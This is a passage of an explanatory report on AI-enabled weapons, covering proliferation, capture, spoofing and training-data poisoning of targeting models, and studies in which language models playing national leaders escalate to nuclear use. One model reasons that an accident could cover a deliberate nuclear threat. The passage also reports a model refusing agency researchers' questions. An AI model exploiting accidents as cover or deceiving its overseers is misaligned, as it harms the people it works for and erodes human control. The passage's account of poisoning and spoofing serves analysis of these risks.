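| Off-the-shelf, such as the Harpy | Money, a willing seller, trained crews and maintenance | High | Larger |
| Specialised, such as uncrewed aircraft that fly beside fighters | Billions of dollars, advanced industry and highly capable armed forces | Low | Largest, and the most likely to destabilise relations between states |

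The knowledge needed to make AI-enabled weapons at home is already widespread. O'Neill and his colleagues describe people who built cat flaps that lock when a camera recognises a cat carrying prey, including one who learned to program for the purpose. Programmers are also much more common than nuclear weapons experts. The study compares the risk with that posed by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 12 people by releasing sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had recruited a trained chemist, but its gas became less pure when it increased production.

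Home-made weapons may run into a similar problem when their makers want them to do more than a simple task. It is fairly easy to recognise two models of tank in a city that contains no others, but recognising many kinds of target in changing weather, through smoke and under camouflage takes far more training data than most small groups can collect. Better cameras and computers also add weight and use more power.

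Buying a finished weapon avoids most of this work, but the buyer has to find a seller. According to the study, Iran poses the greatest risk because it has supplied weapons and training to the Houthis in Yemen and to other allied groups. Some manufacturers design their weapons to require human approval, as the Israeli company Elbit does with its Lanius drone. Skilled users might override that requirement, though not easily, or build a cruder copy without it.

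Skill and money matter little if an autonomous weapon offers no advantage. O'Neill and his colleagues argue that such a weapon spreads only if it works at least as well as what its user already has, costs less and is easy enough to introduce. Autonomous weapons often fail this test. Russian artillery in Ukraine has hit targets within five minutes of a drone spotting them, and automating the decision to fire would save little time because the crew must still load and aim the gun. An armed group with a few cheap piloted drones likewise has little reason to replace its pilots.

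A gang gains little from autonomy if its opponents cannot jam its drones, but it will gain more as police forces buy jammers. Jamming, though a sensible defence against today's drones, may therefore push attackers towards weapons that choose their own targets. Police would then need nets, guns or interceptors as well.

The study, which drew on research up to 2023, predicted that simple weapons would come mainly from weaker actors. Russia's AI Molniya is as fragile and crude as the study would predict, but it comes from a major military power, which can build it in quantities that no armed group could match.

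The World Economic Forum (2022) warned that once somebody adapts civilian drone software for killing, no practical measure will stop the code from spreading. It instead urged states to prevent armed groups from building very large numbers of weapons. This approach is more promising because large arsenals are harder to hide than software. O'Neill and his colleagues doubt that a group could buy, convert and prepare a great many drones without attracting attention.

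### Capture, spoofing and data poisoning

Hostile interference can cause a lawful user's weapon to endanger people it was not meant to harm. The interference may come from an enemy soldier who recovers a wrecked weapon, a hacker on another continent, or an insider, such as a programmer or technician authorized to work on the system.

Capture is the most common way to acquire this technology, because one-way drones often land in enemy territory without exploding. Reading a captured drone's code, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Molniya's, helps defenders hide what the drone looks for, but also helps anyone who wants to copy the weapon. O'Neill and his colleagues expect the war in Ukraine to speed up such copying.

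Hackers can steal the same knowledge without waiting for a drone to crash. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian intelligence, that stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it functioned. The group used Claude at every stage of its operations. There is no sign that the hackers altered any drone, but anyone with the software can take their time searching for things it fails to recognise.

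Spoofing means sending a weapon false signals that it accepts as genuine. Ukrainian electronic-warfare units reportedly do this with satellite navigation signals, and some Russian long-range drones have ended up in Belarus. Diverting a drone protects its intended target, but the drone still carries its warhead and comes down somewhere else. Drones that navigate by camera aren't misled by false satellite signals, though people on the ground can try to mislead the camera with decoys or altered landmarks.

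Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. An insider might label pictures so that a model treats every vehicle with a certain mark as friendly. If the testers' pictures do not include that mark, the model will pass the test with its usual score. An outsider can try something similar when developers gather training data from the internet. The DronDoc team trained its software on combat footage posted by the side it wanted to attack. That side could in principle have doctored some of the footage.

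Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of data poisoning making a weapon kill the wrong people, or of a hacker taking over an autonomous weapon and turning it on its owner. Victims have good reasons to keep such attacks secret, and a successful one could look exactly like an ordinary recognition error. Insiders are probably the greatest concern for a large force, because a single software update can reach every drone.

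### Slaughterbots

The best-known scenario of mass misuse comes from the short film *Slaughterbots*. The Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from technology, released it in November 2017 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, a salesman presents palm-sized drones that recognise a person, fly to their head and set off a small explosive charge. He claims that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

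Russell argues that killing many people with rifles or piloted drones takes many willing participants, who cost money, make mistakes and may reveal the plan. If software does the searching and aiming, the number of victims depends mainly on how many weapons the attacker can afford. The attacker can also choose victims by their faces, uniforms or other features and leave buildings standing, which a nuclear weapon cannot do.

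A rough calculation partly supports this argument. If a pilot can fly ten attacks a day, 10,000 attacks in one day require 1,000 pilots. Autonomous drones need no pilots, but people still have to charge, arm and launch them. If that takes five minutes per drone, 10,000 drones require 833 hours of work, or about 104 people working eight hours each. Software would therefore cut the workforce by roughly nine-tenths, but the attack would still require a large conspiracy of about 100 people.

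Scharre replied the following month in an article that calls the film "very much science fiction" (CNAS, 2017). He accepted that the technology existed but, as quoted in Mind Matters (2018), rejected four other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film, and proposed several layers of defence against the larger drones that blast holes in walls for the others.

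Russell and three colleagues answered in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could still plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Scharre maintained in his final reply in IEEE Spectrum that this was unrealistic for terrorists. He argued that terrorists use cars, guns and home-made bombs because military weapons are hard to obtain in developed countries and hard to smuggle in. He did not rule out simple versions, however. In a 2018 interview with Michigan Public, he said he had taken about three minutes to find the free online tools someone would need to build an autonomous weapon in a garage.

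By October 2026, events had weakened Scharre's point about defences but not refuted it. Two of the countermeasures he listed, jamming and hacking, do little against a drone with no radio link. Physical defences still work, and a Ukrainian interceptor has caught an AI-enabled Molniya drone. But a city cannot put nets over every street, and one drone that got through in Zaporizhzhia was deadly.

Payload remains a serious obstacle to building the palm-sized drone shown in the film. A Swiss government test in 2018 found that a tiny shaped charge against the head would probably be fatal, so the explosive could be small enough, but the drone also has to carry a battery, a camera and a computer that can recognise faces in flight. The Economist reported in 2017 that an experimental aircraft weighing less than 30 grams became unstable near walls because of its own turbulence. The autonomous drones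 that have killed people in Ukraine are far larger, which makes them easier to see and shoot at.

The film's drones also almost never pick the wrong person. If face recognition wrongly matched one stranger in 10,000, a drone searching a crowd of 20,000 for one student would wrongly match about two other people. Scharre described the weapons in the film as fairly discriminate, which seems generous given what happened in Zaporizhzhia. Such errors would matter to an attacker who wants to kill only certain activists, though they may not matter to one who wants to terrorise a city.

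His doubts about smuggling have held up less well. For Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries and launched them beside Russian air bases, which shows that a well-guarded country can miss a large number of drones on its roads. But such an attack takes a lot of work, and a state intelligence service spent about a year and a half preparing this one.

No terrorist group has come close to that, let alone to killing half a city, so Scharre's central prediction has held so far. Russell was right that cheap computers would soon let small drones choose what to attack. In the film, the drones were used by unknown terrorists who had taken over a military technology, whereas in Zaporizhzhia they were used by an army that had bought much of the technology on the civilian market.

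## How a weapons error could start a war

A mistaken strike usually remains a local disaster, but it could start a war if the country it hits believes the attack was deliberate. If both countries have nuclear weapons, their leaders may have only minutes to decide what to believe. Soviet officers faced a similar problem in 1983, when a warning system gave a false alarm of a missile attack.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

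Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow where officers checked alerts from early-warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*), and Soviet leaders suspected that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). That night, an alarm sounded and the system reported that an American missile had taken off. Four more reports followed.

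Forden and his co-authors think the satellite detected sunlight. It was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds then probably reflected sunlight straight into infrared sensors built to detect hot rocket exhaust.

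Petrov judged the alarm false, reasoning that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also doubted the satellite technology, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Radar was potentially the best evidence, because clouds over Montana could not affect a radar in the Soviet Union. But the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to give about 30. Petrov told an interviewer that he had called his superiors after two minutes. If so, the radars could not yet have detected real missiles, and he was relying mainly on his understanding of American strategy.

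Popular accounts that Petrov saved the world probably overstate his part. He had no power to launch missiles. PIR Center's sceptical Russian article *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) cites a retired general who says the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the system for ordering a launch. The main warning centre, one level above Petrov, would have checked the satellite data against other sensors before alerting the country's leaders. Forden and colleagues, however, write that the satellites had been connected to the command system that year, and that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically.

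The Soviet Union had also organised its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. A warning could at most trigger a preliminary order to ready the missiles. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, nevertheless thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. The procedure made that unlikely, but nobody had tested it on frightened people who believed an attack was under way. Petrov's call made it less likely that a false report would reach the leaders with an officer's confirmation.

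### What an automatic response would have done

The answer depends on the rule engineers would have written. A second false alarm helps compare the possible rules. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

| Rule for automatic retaliation | Soviet alarm, 1983 | American alarm, 1979 | Drawback |
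|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on any warning | Launch | Launch | One fault can start a war |
| Launch if the warning shows more than 100 missiles | No launch | Launch | A small first strike goes unanswered |
| Launch if satellites and radars both detect missiles | No launch | No launch | Leaves about 15 minutes instead of 30 |
| Launch after nuclear explosions at home | No launch | No launch | The attack may destroy many of the missiles first |

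In 1983, Petrov judged a missile warning to be false partly because it showed so few missiles. A rule based on that reasoning would have failed in 1979, when a false warning showed a large attack. Checking separate sensors would have worked both times, provided the software read the sensors' data directly rather than the faulty display. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so a system that launched on any warning would have been wrong every time.

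A trained model might distinguish clouds from rocket exhaust better than the Soviet software did. But its developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, only simulations and test launches, so they could not know how well it would perform in a war.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still affect what those people are told. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear command and communications into a wider network that uses AI to analyse incoming information for commanders.

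### From an unintended strike to retaliation

A mistake with a conventional weapon would take longer to lead to that point. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, A and B, are massing troops along a disputed coast.

1. A's autonomous air-defence battery mistakes one of B's patrol aircraft for a missile, much as a Patriot did in 2003, and kills the eight people on board.
2. B knows that it has lost an aircraft but cannot tell a software fault from an order. A's commanders may not know either, because their screens show that the battery hit a missile.
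3. A real attack might well begin by destroying patrol aircraft. B's generals warn that their coastal missiles could be next and that they have ten minutes to use them.
4. B fires at A's batteries. A still believes that it shot down an incoming missile, so it sees a second attack and prepares a larger reply.

What B concludes in step 2 depends heavily on relations between the two countries beforehand. Suppose an accident like this happens in one week out of 1,000, and any planned attack would open with such a shootdown. In a quiet year, B might put the chance of an attack in a given week at 1 in 10,000. A shootdown that week would be about 9% likely to be deliberate. In a crisis, B might put the chance of an attack that week at 1 in 10, and the same shootdown would be about 99% likely to be deliberate.

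An apology would do little to change this, since an attacker could apologise too. If A's weapons were known to malfunction in one week in 100, the figure in a crisis would fall only to about 92%. A poor safety record would make A's explanation slightly more believable, but it would also give A a ready excuse for a deliberate attack.

### Automated systems that react to each other

If both armies automated their replies to save time, step 4 could repeat before anyone understood step 1. Suppose each side programs its drones to answer an attack with 20% more drones than the enemy has just used. If each reply multiplies the size of the attack by *r*, then after *n* replies it will have grown by a factor of

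*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

If each side replies with 1.2 times as many drones as attacked it (*r* = 1.2), an attack by five drones grows to one by 192 after 20 replies. At three seconds per reply, that takes one minute. If each side instead replied with 20% fewer drones than attacked it, the exchange would end almost at once.

If two opposing armies' automated systems each answer an attack with one 20% larger, the exchange could escalate even though each army might consider its own response moderate. Neither army can test the combination in advance because it does not have the enemy's software, whereas the US Navy could test two suppliers' products together on the same stretch of water. UNIDIR lists such a "flash war" as a possible failure and warns that operators may be unable to see a feedback loop directly and may only be able to infer it from its effects. The list came from a meeting of experts,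 and no publicly known war has begun this way.

A loop of this kind occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index briefly stood about 9% below the previous day's close.

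A circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too far too fast, then stopped futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes. Researchers still disagree about how much the one large seller contributed to the drop. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market.

The trading pause worked because all the traders used an exchange that could stop them at the same moment. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile militaries have no shared body that can stop both of them at once, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

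An army could build a circuit breaker into its drones, for instance by making them wait for human approval after ten shots. Even if only one side paused, the exchange would soon end if the enemy's drones were only reacting. But if the enemy had really attacked, people could be killed during the pause, so commanders would be tempted to switch the circuit breaker off in a crisis, when they would be most likely to need it.

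### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave as national leaders or their advisers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games, totaling 329 turns, run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

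At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. When one side made a nuclear-level move, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

Payne also built in accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of being replaced by a more extreme one. The game told the model that had made the move about the accident, but its opponent saw only the result, as B does in step 2. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Two of those were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic step short of all-out war and the game pushed the move to the maximum. The other time, Gemini chose all-out war. In one game, Claude reasoned that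 an earlier accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

The game's rules partly explain this, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Payne also chose the accident rate, so the 86% figure is not a forecast. His most useful result for safety testing may be how much GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the scenario. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking, so the results are better evidence about the effect of imminent defeat than about the effect of haste.

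In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use than Payne did. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. These models faced no opponent and were not losing a game, which may explain much of the difference.

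The models' answers were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that another attempt might have produced the opposite advice.

The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where they could launch against a country that could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Five of them launched in nearly every condition. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the 40% to 93%, while an instruction to reason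 in Japanese produced 37%. With 30 runs per condition, the percentages are rough, but the differences between 0%, 40% and 93% are too large to be chance.

None of these studies can show what a government would do. Real leaders can telephone the other side, ask for more information or wait. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it does not show whether models are more warlike than officers. The risk of war depends on whether a model's advice changes what an officer does, which these experiments did not test because no officers took part.

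### Why accidents seldom lead to war

Human leaders have often shown the restraint that Payne's models lacked. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew about 120 km into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, even though the two nuclear powers had bombed each other's territory three years earlier and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly.

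Leaders may find the loss of a machine easier to accept than the loss of a crew. In June 2019, Iran deliberately shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared retaliatory strikes but called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. This makes uncrewed patrols safer when a drone is lost, but it does not help when a drone kills people. Governments may also send drones on provocative flights that they would not order a crew to make, which would lead to more incidents.

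Leaders can also choose to treat an error as an attack. In August 1964, the crews of American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin misread their sonar and radar and reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never took place. The United States bombed North Vietnam within about a day, and Congress then authorised the president to use force. President Johnson's government was already considering a wider war, so the report made escalation easier but was not its only cause.

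The record of near misses is reassuring but short. If 30 serious incidents between nuclear powers had all ended peacefully, the true chance of war could still be nearly 10% per incident. Payne also raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since everyone who studies these crises lives in a world where none of them led to nuclear war. Even a small risk adds up if automated weapons make incidents more common. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war, 200 incidents would carry an 18% chance of at least one war.

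The time leaders have to respond probably matters more than the number of incidents. The Indian missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, but after it crashed, Pakistan's leaders had days to decide how to respond. The argument that accidents seldom cause wars is convincing for incidents like that one, but much weaker for a missile warning or an exchange between automated weapons, because the fighting could spread before a leader willing to treat the first strike as a mistake had heard about it.

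## Rules and safeguards

In 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, an AI company fought the Pentagon in court after refusing to let its models run such weapons, and 128 states debated a treaty in Geneva. The policy, the company's refusal and the treaty are all attempts to limit AI-enabled weapons, but none covers all four causes of harm: poor engineering, inadequate training, careless deployment and misuse.

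### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explains that the appropriate level differs between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander can satisfy the rule by deciding carefully when and where to launch, even if nobody approves each strike.

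Officials often describe the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that it required a person to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he "is simply wrong". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official later made the same mistake, citing the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". People who believe these descriptions may rely on a requirement for human authorisation that does not exist.

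The directive's practical requirements are more demanding:

- **Testing.** The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If its behaviour changes, for example because a model has learned from new data, testers must examine it again.
- **Training.** Operators need adequate training, up-to-date procedures and controls that they can readily understand.
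- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need.

The first two requirements directly address poor engineering and inadequate training. The limits on time and area also help prevent careless deployment, though the commander sets them. However, the directive has wide exemptions. It does not cover mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against fast attacks. Several of the accidents in earlier sections involved systems that these exemptions would cover.

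| Case | How the current directive would apply |
|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Testing and training rules apply, but probably not the senior review |
| Drone boats, 2025 | Not at all, if the boats were unarmed |
| Minab, 2026 | To the missiles, which hit the building they were aimed at, but probably not to Maven |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Not at all, because the drone was Russian |

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 revision an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense were more positive, mainly because the new text made the process easier to follow. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. Clearer instructions help engineers who want to comply. It is harder to tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a bad weapon, because the department did not comment when DefenseScoop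 asked about the reviews in 2023. Congress has since required notice of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on approvals and deployments.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), criticises "undue bureaucracy" and directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster. It also requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. If it has, the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons.

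Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also pointed out that the United States could lose the use of bases on an ally's territory after an accident there, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This is a good reason to keep the test against an adaptive enemy, since a weapon that passes only ordinary trials may be easy to fool.

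The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. In the revised doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates moving from human approval to human supervision and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

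In September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days. That is reasonable, because troops without a defence may die while they wait for approval. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time, but its safety depends on the definition of "the same use", because a gun cleared for a desert outpost might be dangerous at a base beside a civilian airport.

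New software rules that took effect the same month are more cautious. They require a person to review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may set its own limits on how its AI is used. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI companies to accept all lawful uses. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February 2026, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the department moved to stop its contractors from using Claude on department work.

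PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and strike targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. Language models' inconsistent answers in simulated crises support his caution, but they are much weaker evidence about the small image-recognition models that guide most autonomous drones, because those models are a different technology.

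The department's case also concerned reliability. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, says the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also held that the law and the chain of command, rather than the company that sells a tool, should determine how the armed forces use it.

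That fear is a stronger objection to unexpected refusals than to the contract. A commander who knows in advance that Claude may not be used for autonomous weapons can plan without it. Aircraft engine manufacturers also set operating limits, and a commander who ignores them is careless. But a manufacturer usually cannot shut down an engine in flight because it disapproves of the mission.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The judges considered only whether the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic would restrict the model, and did not decide whether Claude was fit to control weapons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the matter depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought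 the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California had ruled that a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different law was unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted to "make a public example" of the company and had no clear basis for believing that it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The two rulings are compatible because the law in the California case requires a bad motive, while the Washington court held that the law in its case does not.

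Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

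In contract language published early in 2026, OpenAI instead accepted all lawful uses but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 contains no general requirement for human control, so the clause forbids little, and the department can change its own policy. OpenAI's decision to supply its models only through the cloud is a firmer limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach them.

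Trump's June order made the department's position general policy. It prohibits companies from having the ability to disable or degrade AI systems that troops depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The ban on disabling systems protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind or a hacker breaks into its network. But it also means that a company that finds a dangerous fault in its model has to persuade the Pentagon to switch the model off.

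A supplier's limit can therefore prevent some careless deployment, but only of the supplier's own product. It does not affect the drones in Zaporizhzhia, because their makers did not need an American contract.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

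In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether it would be binding. Under the elements' two-tier approach, which Germany and France support, states would ban weapons entirely beyond human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. According to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the text lacks provisions on predictability, reliability and the ability to trace what a weapon did. It also leaves out AI that selects targets for people to approve, so it would not have applied to Maven or Lavender.

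Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed moving on to treaty negotiations at the review conference in November. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding ban. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States also wanted the next stage to last five years. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

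The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and governments will decide.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Anews reports that the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and that restricts the rest. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities".

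Comparing the decision with earlier ones makes Nakamitsu's view easier to defend. The previous review conference, in 2021, agreed only to consider proposals during ten days of meetings the following year. But the same few military powers that blocked negotiations then can still block a treaty in 2028.

### Whom a treaty would bind

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recommends this route, which produced the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

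Verification is another obstacle. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can yet make such a distinction for AI models. An inspector who opens a drone may find a camera and a computer that could be used for either terminal guidance or autonomous search, and an army could change the software after the inspection. Fujimoto and Benz therefore see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their weapons without agreeing to give any up.

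A state that follows legal advice would give up banned weapons even if nobody could detect a violation, but a government that already orders unlawful attacks has much less reason to comply. The Russian pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson were breaking laws that had existed for decades. Ukraine's rule against fully autonomous targeting restrained a developer who wanted to use such targeting more widely, but it did not stop Russia from sending the Molniya to a petrol station.

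Binding careful states is still worthwhile, because careful states also cause accidents. American forces shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 and bombed the school in Minab. A treaty could require the kind of testing and checking that might have prevented those deaths. The September text's gaps on predictability and reliability are therefore a serious weakness for preventing accidents, since a rule against them has to cover both.

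A treaty could also make misuse somewhat harder. The UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people may reach armed groups and criminals unless states ban them. A ban could shrink the market for finished weapons, though it would not stop someone from building a crude one at home. A ban would also help prosecutors, because it is easier to prove that a commander launched a banned weapon than to prove what he intended it to hit.

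The law of war weighs civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. A ban on certain weapons would not solve this problem. Hehir wants strict limits on where, when and how armies use AI-enabled weapons, which armies can adopt without a treaty.

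### Limits on area, time and target

A smaller search area contains fewer things to mistake for a target. If a drone examines every vehicle in its area, the expected number of wrong detections is

vehicles per square kilometre × area × error rate

Suppose there are 20 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of them for army trucks. A search of 10 square kilometres will produce two wrong detections on average, and a search of one square kilometre only 0.2.

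A moving target is more likely to escape from a smaller search area. A truck driving at 30 km/h from the centre of a circular area of 10 square kilometres reaches the edge in about three and a half minutes, compared with just over one minute for an area of 1 square kilometre. Cutting the area by 90% removes 90% of the wrong detections but only about two-thirds of the time available. This trade-off is worthwhile near a town, but less so in an empty desert, where there are few civilian vehicles to hit.

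Limiting how long a weapon may search reduces its effectiveness more than some other restrictions do. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles while it waits for a radar to switch on. If it had to stop searching after ten minutes, a radar crew could defeat it by keeping the radar off for eleven. An army could instead allow long searches only for targets that civilian objects rarely resemble, such as air-defence radars.

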